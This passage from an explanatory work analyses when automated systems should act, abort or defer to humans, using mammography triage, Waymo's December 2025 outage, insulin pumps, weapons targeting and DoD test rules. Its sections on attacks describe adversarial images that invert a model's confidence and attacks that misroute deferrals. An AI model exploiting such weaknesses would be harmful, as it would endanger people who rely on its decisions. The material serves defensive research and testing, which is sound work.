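Breast screening is a useful test of deferral because most European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram, which gives researchers a standard for comparison. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past examinations. An AI model gave each one a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the model alone determined whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists decided. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

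| | Two radiologists | AI when certain, radiologists otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |

The uncertainty estimate separated easier cases from harder ones. The model ranked a random examination with cancer above a random one without it 96% of the time when it was certain and 87% of the time when it was uncertain. Even when it was certain, the model found slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists did (85.4% against 88.9%). The benefit was therefore less work at nearly the same accuracy.

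The model was more often uncertain about mammograms of younger women with dense breasts. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) explains that radiologists also miss more cancers in dense breasts, because the tissue can hide a tumour. Under selective reading, the images radiologists find hardest would therefore make up a larger share of their work. The Dutch study looked back at ordinary screening, so it can't show how radiologists would perform if they no longer read many of the easier examinations.

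A newer Spanish trial tested a related rule during live screening. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women whose examinations went through both ordinary double reading and an AI strategy. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, according to a summary by OncoDaily. It cleared those scoring 1 to 7 without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, so the researchers couldn't conclude that the AI strategy was no worse on that measure. The trial can't separate the effect of referral from the effect of giving radiologists AI support on the referred cases.

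In a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, described by ecancer, the AI sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Ciurescu and colleagues report that this cut reading by 44% and raised cancer detection by 29%. This fallback saves less work than the Spanish one, but a person looks at every woman's images.

A clinic can't simply copy a threshold from these results. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that across studies of triage and referral, cancer detection hardly changed and recalls fell by 11%. It attributes the steady detection rates to thresholds that each study had tuned to preserve the local programme's usual sensitivity. Ciurescu and colleagues found that AI accuracy varied so much between studies that each programme should test a system on its own patients before using it.

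### The San Francisco power cut

In the mammogram studies, a referred case could wait for a radiologist without blocking anyone. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The staff send an answer but don't drive the car, which waits until the answer arrives.

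Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog and some cars had waited long enough to add to the congestion. In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual number. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

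The filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The count includes cars held up by ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark signals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The city says its records undercount the problems, but also that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

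Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time" and rejected the idea that the event was exceptional (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

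Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. A Waymo manager told a city hearing that cars no longer need to request confirmation at dark signals during a regional outage, ABC7 News reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company declined at the same hearing to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

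The change should prevent many false aborts, but it also removes a human check at a time when other drivers may be behaving erratically. In its account of the outage, Waymo doesn't say how often staff told a car not to go, so outsiders can't tell how many wrongful crossings the checks had been preventing.

### Why the queue grew so fast

Waymo hasn't published its request rates, but invented figures can illustrate how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute and usually receive 20. A power cut then raises arrivals to 100 a minute. The backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. If staff take requests in order, a new one then waits 600/40 = 15 minutes. If arrivals then return to 20 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 20 a minute and takes half an hour to clear.

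The daily average would not reveal this problem. Even if the surge lasted a full hour, requests would average about 23 a minute over the day, little more than half of what the staff can handle. Aborts caused by a shared event, such as a power cut, thick fog or a faulty software update, arrive together, but a staffing plan based on the daily average treats requests as independent.

Doubling the staff's capacity to 80 requests a minute would leave 200 requests waiting after ten minutes and cut the wait to two and a half minutes. Sending the fleet a single message that removed two-thirds of the requests would do better, because only 33 a minute would arrive and the original staff could keep up. Companies should therefore look for questions they can answer for the whole fleet at once.

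The length of the queue also affects the best threshold. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions or passes them to experts. The paper proves that the best rule defers only when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of asking, including the delay this causes for later requests. When the queue is full, the system can't defer.

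A simplified calculation, which counts only the new request's own wait, shows how much a queue can lower the confidence threshold. Suppose the penalty is 200 for an error, 1 for the expert's time and 2 for each minute of waiting. If the expert is always right, as Saketos and colleagues assume, the threshold with no queue is 1 − 1/200, or 0.995. A 15-minute wait raises the total penalty for asking to 31 and lowers the threshold to 0.845.

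For a robotaxi, following that rule would mean taking more risks at junctions because the company had too few staff. The calculation also assumes that the car can only go or wait where it is. A company could instead send cars to the kerb as soon as requests start to surge, or limit its fleet to the size its staff can support during a shared failure.

### Insulin pumps that hand back control too often

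Frequent handovers can also lead people to stop using the automation. The Medtronic 670G, the first commercially approved pump of its kind, uses glucose sensor readings to adjust a patient's background insulin. In some situations, it leaves automatic mode and the patient has to take over.

The Endocrine Society reported on 83 patients aged 6 to 25 who had asked one hospital clinic for the pump. Sixteen of them, or 19%, stopped using it within months, mainly because it needed too many calibrations and kept forcing them out of automatic mode. In a separate study of young people, described by Diabetes Research Connection, use of automatic mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth. Twenty-eight participants, or 30% according to Healio (2020), gave up the system altogether. The review *Closed-loop systems* cites a similar figure for adults, 33% after a year.

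None of these studies varied only the number of exits, so they can't show how many patients abandoned the pump because of exits alone. Patients also disliked the finger-prick tests and sensor errors. But the results suggest that an unnecessary exit can do more harm than one spell of manual control. If it contributes to a patient's decision to abandon the pump, the patient loses the benefit of all the pump's later decisions. A designer who assessed each false abort separately would miss this harm and set the threshold too high.

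Medtronic's next system left automatic mode 1.3 times a week, according to MDedge. Participants spent 95% of the time in that mode, compared with 33% for those who had previously used the 670G. The device started 71% of the exits, most often because the sensor wasn't working. A trial that compared the two systems directly, summarised in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, found that the newer one kept patients' glucose in the target range for longer without a notable change in the time they spent with low glucose. The newer system also adjusted insulin differently, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to fewer exits, but in this case patients were no less safe with fewer handovers.

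### Ignored alarms and automatic approval

People who keep a system switched on may still stop paying attention to it. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to computer reminders about their patients. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, so busier or more complicated visits may explain part of the drop.

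The share of requests that reveal a real problem matters, as does the total number of requests. In a laboratory experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search pictures for a target object. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

This weakens the case for a strict threshold, because it sends people more harmless cases. Suppose the delivery drone refers every site scoring below its threshold to an operator, who recognises all the clear sites but misses obstructed ones at roughly the rates in that experiment. At a threshold of 0.80, the drone refers 300 sites, 55% of them obstructed, and at 0.99 it refers 3,000, only 9% of them obstructed.

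| Threshold | Requests | Wrongful landings by the drone alone | Obstructions the operator misses | Total wrongful landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 300 | 136 | about 11 | 147 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 21 | about 45 | 66 |

The strict threshold still prevents 81 wrongful landings, but it would prevent 115 if the operator made no mistakes. At 0.99, the operator also causes more wrongful landings than the drone does. The miss rates come from volunteers looking at artificial pictures, so a real operator's could be quite different. But a company that assumes its operators never miss anything will ask them too often.

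A separate problem is that a person who does look at the case may approve the machine's suggestion uncritically. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even in the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

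A deferral system refers a decision to a person when the machine's confidence is low, so the machine's suggestion is more likely to be wrong than usual. Designers can reduce the risk that the person accepts a wrong suggestion by having them record a judgement before seeing it, although this takes longer and lengthens any queue. The same applies to people who approve a weapon's targets or a software agent's actions.

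Airport security managers can check whether screeners are still paying attention by having X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. The managers can then measure how many each screener misses. A drone company could likewise mix recorded images of sites known to be obstructed into its operators' requests, provided the tests did not delay real requests.

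## Testing the rule and watching it in service

A delivery drone's test results come from one period of flying, with one camera and one mix of landing sites. Buyers and regulators usually see only a summary, and a developer can make it look good by choosing what to leave out.

### What a test report should contain

A useful report gives both error rates with their uncertainty, the coverage, and the harm the fallback caused. The table shows these figures for the drone at a threshold of 0.975, assuming again that 5% of returning drones run out of power and ditch.

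| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful landings, as a share of landings | 48 of 8,500 | 0.56% | 0.42% to 0.75% |
| False aborts, as a share of clear sites | 1,248 of 9,700 | 12.9% | 12.2% to 13.5% |
| Coverage | 8,500 of 10,000 | 85% | 84.3% to 85.7% |
| Ditched drones, as a share of aborts | 75 of 1,500 | 5.0% | 4.0% to 6.2% |

The counts are needed because a developer can present the same 1,248 false aborts as 12.9% of clear sites, 12.5% of approaches or 83% of aborts. The last row is the most likely to be missing. Without it, readers would learn about 48 accidents but not about the other 75.

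The report also needs separate results for each important condition. Suppose 1,000 of the approaches took place in fog, and the drone landed in 500 of them, including 16 times at an obstructed site. Its selective risk in fog was 3.2%, eight times the 0.4% in clear weather. With only 500 landings, the interval is wide, from 1.8% to 5.2%, but even its lower end is well above the overall figure. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that few studies of selective classification test changed conditions, and that those few mostly add unfamiliar kinds of object and neglect familiar objects that look different, such as a lawn under snow.

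Some conditions appear only at scale. Waymo said that its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller power cuts before the San Francisco outage of December 2025, so a test with one car at one dark traffic signal would probably have gone well too. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios, so a car may be unable to get remote help in the very emergency that makes it necessary. Philip Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly".

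Reporting results separately for different groups of people also guards against a dishonest operator. Rabanser warns that an operator could misuse uncertainty to disadvantage particular users while the overall figures stayed good. For example, a lender could set its software to assign falsely low confidence to applicants from one district and send them all to a slow manual review. The lender's error rate would not rise, and only comparing abort rates between districts would expose the practice.

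### A maximum risk and a minimum coverage

A developer can lower selective risk without improving the system. Raising the drone's threshold from 0.975 to 0.99 cuts selective risk from 0.56% to 0.30% but adds 1,473 false aborts. The developer could truthfully advertise that the rate of bad landings had almost halved, without mentioning the extra false aborts.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a requirement that closes this loophole by setting both limits together:

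P(selective risk ≤ α and coverage ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the highest acceptable error rate among the actions taken, c is the lowest acceptable coverage, and δ is the permitted chance that an unlucky sample leads the developer to choose a threshold that misses either target. A system that never acts would meet a limit on the number of wrongful actions, but it would fail Tan's requirement because its coverage is zero. According to Tan, earlier methods maximise or report coverage but don't guarantee it together with the error rate.

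Suppose a regulator sets α at 0.8%, c at 80% and δ at 5%, and the drone's operator chooses a threshold of 0.975 before looking at the test data. Splitting the 5% equally between the two targets gives an upper bound of 0.75% on selective risk and a lower bound of 84.3% on coverage, so the drone passes. A threshold of 0.99 would fail because coverage is only 70%, and a threshold of 0.95 would fail because selective risk is 0.83% before any allowance for chance. Some systems can't pass at any threshold. The hospital program that assigned stays to care pathways could keep its errors below 5% only by handling at most 3% of stays, so a test with a coverage floor would correctly reject it as not ready.

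Coverage and selective risk both depend on which cases are in the test. A developer could raise coverage and lower selective risk by adding thousands of approaches to empty car parks. Tan therefore ties the guarantee to a declared population of cases and a fixed version of the system, and requires recalibration after a material change to either. The coverage floor should apply to the whole test population, not to each day. In thick fog the drone ought to turn back from most sites, and a rule requiring 80% coverage that morning would force it to land where it could not see.

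No one has yet tested the requirement in practice. Tan's own demonstration, a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, used fixed geometric checks and human judgement, rather than a statistical threshold, to decide which AI-generated designs to accept.

### When obstructed sites become more common

A score that was accurate in testing can become inaccurate without any change to the software. Suppose the drone moves to a district full of building work, where 9% of sites are obstructed instead of 3%, but clear and obstructed sites each look the same as before.

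The correction uses odds, meaning the chance that a site is clear divided by the chance that it is obstructed. A score of 0.975 stands for odds of 39 to 1. Across all sites, the odds were 97/3, or about 32, and have fallen to 91/9, or about 10. The new odds for a site scored 0.975 are therefore

39 × (91/9) / (97/3) ≈ 12.2

which is a probability of about 92%. The drone is now landing at sites with an 8% chance of an obstruction when its operator intended to accept at most 2.5%. To restore that limit, the operator has to turn the calculation round. The old score needs odds of 39 × (97/3) / (91/9), or about 125 to 1, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.992. Correcting every score and keeping the threshold at 0.975 would lead to the same landings.

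The table shows outcomes over 10,000 approaches, using the earlier costs of 200 for a wrongful landing and 5 for an abort. The threshold is 0.99, the nearest one with known results.

| | 3% obstructed, threshold 0.975 | 9% obstructed, threshold 0.975 | 9% obstructed, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 85% | 81% | 66% |
| Wrongful landings | 48 | 144 | 63 |
| Selective risk | 0.56% | 1.78% | 0.95% |
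| Total cost | 17,100 | 38,400 | 29,500 |

Coverage falls by only four points while wrongful landings triple, so an operator who watched coverage alone might miss the problem. The lowest scores are a much better signal. In the original data, 54.7% of obstructed sites and 1.4% of clear ones scored below 0.80. If b is the share of sites that are obstructed, then

share of scores below 0.80 = 0.547b + 0.014(1 − b)

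At an obstruction rate of 3%, 3.0% of scores fall below 0.80. If that share rises to 6.2%, solving for b gives an obstruction rate of 9%, so the operator can estimate the new rate from the scores alone. At 10,000 approaches a year, the number of scores below 0.80 would rise from about 25 to about 52 a month, and the operator would probably notice within the first month.

The estimate fails if the new obstructions look different from the old ones. If builders have strung thin cables across gardens and the camera can't detect them, the sites will still score above 0.99 and the share of low scores will barely change. Only damaged drones or inspections of landing sites would reveal the cables.

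### Attacks that stop a system and attacks that make it act

An attacker can try to make the system confident and wrong, so that it acts when it should have aborted, or to make it abort so often that it is useless. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a 2021 poster by Johnson, Miller and colleagues, lists an adversary who jams or shuts down a system separately from one who takes control of it or corrupts its output.

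People can induce aborts without technical skill. In the summer of 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel protested against robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on the cars' hoods. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how a car would switch on its hazard lights and stay put until somebody removed the cone. In Denver, where Waymo began service in September 2026, a man has been boxing in its cars with cones and throwing eggs at them. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports about 30 incidents. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that the district attorney's office declined to bring charges because it found no damage. Laws against vandalism may offer little protection when an attacker can trigger an abort without damaging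 the car.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), a security study of the software that plans a self-driving car's behaviour, notes that earlier work had looked for planning errors that made a car too aggressive, but not for those that made it too cautious. It calls weaknesses that make a car stop for no good reason "semantic denial-of-service" vulnerabilities, after the attacks that disable a website by flooding it with requests.

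Making the cars less sensitive to cones would be a poor remedy, because they already sometimes fail to stop when they should. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said that a Waymo drove through the cones of a highway construction zone and then sped up. Fortune (2023) reported that San Francisco's fire chief had logged 66 robotaxi incidents by July 2023, in which cars ran over fire hoses and blocked fire engines. The cars need to get better at recognizing which cones mark a real closure, and changing the threshold can't improve that.

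### Attacks on the confidence score itself

An attacker with access to the software can do more damage. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models that answer questions about pictures. Small changes to a picture lowered a model's confidence when its answer was right and raised it when the answer was wrong, without changing the answer. An abort rule based on these scores would therefore abort when the model was right and proceed when it was wrong.

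The researchers tested seven confidence scores on three sets of questions. They measured how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is random, and anything lower means the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. On unaltered pictures, the typical score's ranking quality was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. Under attack, it was 0.09 or less in every combination, assuming the attacker knew which answers were right. For the two scores that could be fairly tested without this knowledge, an attacker who treated confident answers as right still pushed ranking quality below 0.5.

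In a simulation, an abort rule with a fixed threshold let through 10% of wrong answers in normal use. In the worst case, the attack made the rule accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, on questions it normally got right half the time, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Accepting every answer would have given 50%, so using the rule was worse than having none. The attack needs full access to the model's internals and control over the picture, and it does not carry over from one model to another. It is therefore a bigger danger to systems built on models that anyone can download.

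This result seems to conflict with *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), which studies people who alter their own details to get a favourable decision. It proves that having the option to abstain never leaves the decision-maker worse off. But the proof assumes that the decision-maker uses the option optimally, given how people will respond. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set their threshold on clean data and, as most companies would, kept it fixed while the attacker changed the scores.

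Theory also shows that a system cannot always limit its total errors by abstaining more often. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a system that learns from a stream of inputs, into which an adversary can insert its own. In the hardest case the paper constructs, the total number of wrong answers and needless abstentions must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, however the system divides its errors between the two.

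Systems that refer cases to people or other models have an additional weakness, since an attacker can change who gets the case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, consider attackers who overload an expert or steer paid referrals to a business partner. They tested a system that divided images among a classifier and three simulated experts, one of them weak, and compared it with a version they had trained to resist such attacks.

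| | Ordinary system | Hardened system |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that misroutes cases | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Hardening lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when nobody attacks and raises it by 32.6 points under misrouting attacks. If all errors are equally bad, hardening is worthwhile once attacks affect about 15% of cases. Few public services face that many attacks in normal times, but a military system might face that many all at once.

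### Defences and their side effects

Independent sensors make a system harder to fool, but how much harder depends on how the system combines their readings. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling any one sensor, independently of the others.

| Rule for acting | Chance of causing a wrongful action | Chance of causing a false abort |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 10% |
| Two sensors, both must find the site clear | 1% | 19% |
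| Two sensors, either may find it clear | 19% | 1% |
| Three sensors, by majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring two sensors to agree prevents most induced confidence but nearly doubles the chance of an induced abort, because an attacker can cause one by fooling either sensor. Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces both risks. This calculation doesn't hold if one trick works on several sensors, as it would if all three were cameras. More sensors also wouldn't help a robotaxi with a traffic cone on its hood, since they would be right that the cone is there. The car needs information about the setting, such as whether the city has any roadworks on that street.

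A separate AI model that checks the main model's answers gives some protection as long as the attacker can't access it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that such checkers averaged a ranking quality of 0.66 on normal pictures and 0.57 on pictures altered to attack the main model. The average fell to 0.48 when the attacker could submit pictures to the checker and see its scores, and to 0.29 when the attacker had full access. A company that relies on a checker should therefore guard its scores as carefully as a password.

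Training a score to resist attack has worked less well. In one group of trained scores, the most accurate had a ranking quality of 0.87 on normal pictures and 0.06 under attack. Training it harder to resist attack raised its ranking quality under attack to 0.39, still worse than random, and lowered it on normal pictures to 0.63. The researchers retrained only the score, not the underlying model, so changing the model too might work better. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains the whole classifier to minimise selective risk under attack at a chosen coverage. Selective risk under attack at a fixed coverage is a sensible figure for testers to report, whether or not that training works in a given system.

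Limits on repeated aborts reduce the damage from attacks that aim to stop a system. For instance, after three aborts at the same address in an hour, the drone company could stop sending drones there and have a person investigate. A cap on referrals from one source would keep a single attacker from filling the operators' queue. The limit must never lower the threshold. If the drone landed on its fourth attempt because it had already turned back three times, anyone who could cause three aborts could also cause a wrongful landing.

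### Finding out whether an abort was false

Operators seldom learn whether an abort was false, because the landing that would have shown this never took place. Wrongful landings are easy to see, and each accident is a reason to raise the threshold, so rules tend to become stricter over time. The operator then never gathers the evidence that would justify lowering the threshold. Waymo loosened its rule at dark traffic signals after the San Francisco outage, but its stopped cars were plainly visible in the middle of the street.

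One way to get the missing outcomes is shadow running, in which the software makes decisions on live data but controls nothing. A human pilot flies the drone, and the software records whether it would have landed. When the pilot lands where the software would have aborted, the operator learns whether the abort would have been false. But the pilot will also refuse some sites, probably the worst ones, so the landings alone make the software look too cautious. Shadow running also works poorly for long sequences of decisions, because once a driver brakes when the software would not have, the recording no longer shows the situation the software would have faced next.

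Reviewing recordings is cheaper and can cover every abort. Two staff members could watch the drone's video and judge whether each site was clear. But they see the same fog and shadows that caused the software's errors, so they will often make the same ones. Recordings also can't show what would have happened later, which is why the panel in the defibrillator trial could not tell whether a rhythm would have stopped by itself.

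Random audits give the most trustworthy answer. At a threshold of 0.975, the drone aborts 1,500 approaches a year. Suppose the company picks 150 of them at random and immediately sends someone, or a second drone with a different sensor, to inspect the site. If 125 of the 150 sites turn out to be clear, the estimated share of false aborts is 83%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.833 × 0.167 / 150) ≈ 0.06

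or 6 percentage points. The company can conclude that between about 1,160 and 1,340 of its aborts were false. The choice has to be random. If the company inspected only the aborts that customers complained about, it would find too many clear sites, because people with a van parked on the lawn know why the drone left.

An audit of this size is large enough to measure the false-abort rate but too small to decide whether the threshold should move. To judge a threshold of 0.95, the company needs to know how many of the 700 sites scoring between 0.95 and 0.975 were obstructed. With these costs, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if fewer than 2.5% of them were. A random 150 aborts would include about 70 such sites, perhaps three of them obstructed, and the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 12%. Inspecting all 700 and finding 28 obstructed would narrow the interval to between 2.7%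 and 5.7%, which is entirely above 2.5%, so the threshold should stay at 0.975. The company should therefore inspect mostly the sites just below the threshold, and give the remaining aborts proportionally more weight when it estimates the overall rate.

Software that takes reversible actions can also act on a small random share of the cases it would normally abort, and observe the real outcomes instead of guessing them. For the drone, trying 1% of the aborted landings would mean 15 attempts a year, of which two or three would hit an obstruction, so this method is unacceptable near people.

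### What should trigger retuning, and who decides

A company should decide what will trigger a review before it has a reason to want a particular answer. One trigger is a change to the system or its work, such as a new camera, a software update or a new city, because the old test data no longer describe the current operation. Another is a change in the fallback, such as when ageing batteries make the flight home more dangerous.

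Monitoring can also trigger a review of the rule. The drone makes about four wrongful landings a month at a threshold of 0.975. If the company reviews the rule after any month with ten or more, chance alone will cause a needless review about once in ten years. If obstructed sites rise to 9%, the expected number becomes 12 a month, and the count will reach ten in the first month about three times in four. For a system whose errors are too rare or too serious to count this way, the company has to rely on earlier signs, such as the share of very low scores, the abort rate in each area and the results of audits.

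If a company doesn't set its own triggers, someone else may set them. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then recalled its cars for a software update to fix how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

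Nobody whose bonus depends on the number of deliveries should be able to change a threshold. A reasonable arrangement lets staff on duty tighten the rule at once in an emergency, but requires someone outside the delivery business to approve any loosening after seeing fresh data. Even a tighter rule can be dangerous, because it sends more drones home and more questions to the operators. The staff on duty should therefore choose from settings that the company has already tested, including the fallback. Every change needs a record of the old and new thresholds, the reason, the expected number of each type of error and a review date. As a similar safeguard, Tan's framework keeps a versioned record of the evidence that each AI task depends on, and returns the task to the organisation's non-AI process if any of that evidence is inadequate.

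### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The US Defense Department has turned many of these practices into rules for its own systems. Its Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), which took effect in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including weapons. Testers must hold back an independent set of test data that shares no cases with the developer's data and that the developer never sees. The set must include ordinary conditions, unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs, and it should grow over time.

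The manual requires tests against deliberate attack, including attempts to deceive a system and to corrupt the data it learns from. Testers must combine live trials with simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely. They must also assess the people involved, for instance whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

Testing continues after the system enters service. Each programme needs a monitoring plan and a list of criteria that trigger new tests. Test organisations must make it possible to detect promptly when incoming data start to differ from the test data, and must support ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, explains that manuals like this one set requirements for programmes, and separate guidebooks explain how to meet them.

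The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as performance measures and leaves each programme to add others that suit its mission. Precision is the share of a system's positive findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real positives that it finds. If "clear" is the positive finding, the drone's precision is 99.4% (one minus its selective risk) and its recall is 87% (one minus its false-abort rate among clear sites), so the two measures together cover both errors. If "obstructed" is the positive finding, the same flights give a precision of 17% and a recall of 84%. A programme therefore has to state which finding it counts as positive, and should also report coverage and the harm from aborts.

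In the Modern War Institute article, Burak Oktenli, who proposed the recovery rule for jammed weapons, also identifies a gap in testing. The department already requires tests under electronic attack and in degraded states, but it does not explicitly require testers to record what a weapon is permitted to do at each moment. Without that record, a test could show that a weapon never fired at the wrong target but miss the seconds when it would have been free to do so.

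Despite its broad title, the manual mainly covers systems that learn from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore applies to an image classifier that picks out vehicles for a weapon, but not to a language model that advises the weapon's operator.

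## Weapons that must decide whether to engage

An image classifier that picks out vehicles performs only one of the tasks that lead to an attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) lists others that software may perform, such as tracking possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and timing the shot. Each task can have its own threshold, but the confidence scores measure different things.

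| Decision | What the score should estimate | Fallback when it is low | Result of a wrongful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | That something is there | Keep looking | A false alarm takes up attention |
| Classifying | That it belongs to a category, such as "truck" | Label it "unknown" | Later steps start from a wrong label |
| Tracking | That it is the same object as before | Drop the track | The system follows the wrong object |
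| Recommending | That a commander could lawfully choose it | Show the evidence without a recommendation | An operator may approve a bad suggestion |
| Attacking | That this attack, now, is lawful and intended | Hold fire | People may die |

A low threshold is often sensible for detection, since a person or another sensor can check the result. It becomes dangerous if a later stage attacks based on the detection score.

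### From a vehicle to a lawful target

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that an object is a vehicle, and that this score is calibrated. The probability that the object is a lawful target is

P(vehicle) × P(in military use, if a vehicle) × P(lawful to attack now, if in military use)

If 80% of the vehicles on that road are in military use, and 95% of those could lawfully be attacked, the probability that the attack would be lawful is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68%. On a road where only 10% of vehicles are in military use, the probability is under 9%. The classifier's confidence is 90% in both places because the picture of the vehicle is equally clear.

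The last factor is partly a legal judgement. A military vehicle may be an ambulance, or its crew may be surrendering. The attack may also be unlawful because it would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. Better images can improve an estimate of how many bystanders are present, but no one can tell from images alone whether the harm would be excessive.

People make the same mistake without software. In Kabul on August 29, 2021, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota for hours. They correctly identified it as a car but wrongly believed it carried explosives for the Islamic State. It belonged to an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. An Air Force inspector general's review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication.

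A reported Israeli system shows how a score for likely militant affiliation can end up being used to authorise attacks. Yuval Abraham (2024), writing in *+972 Magazine*, cited Israeli intelligence officers who described Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza by their likely links to militant groups. They said the army approved its wide use after a check of several hundred cases found it 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. If 10% of those were errors, 3,700 people on the list would have had no such affiliation, and affiliation alone doesn't make someone a lawful target. The officers also said that lowering the threshold added more people to the list. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts compare intelligence.

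### What the law requires in case of doubt

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which most states have joined but the United States has not. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as homes and schools. Article 57 requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

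Read as an abort rule, Article 50 makes holding fire the fallback, and Article 57 requires the check to continue until the commit point. The second duty is hard to fulfil with a weapon that searches for an hour after losing contact with its operator. If nobody is watching and the software can't recognise a school bus or a surrender, anyone who could stop the attack may never learn that circumstances have changed. A commander can reduce this risk by limiting the weapon to a place and time where such changes are unlikely.

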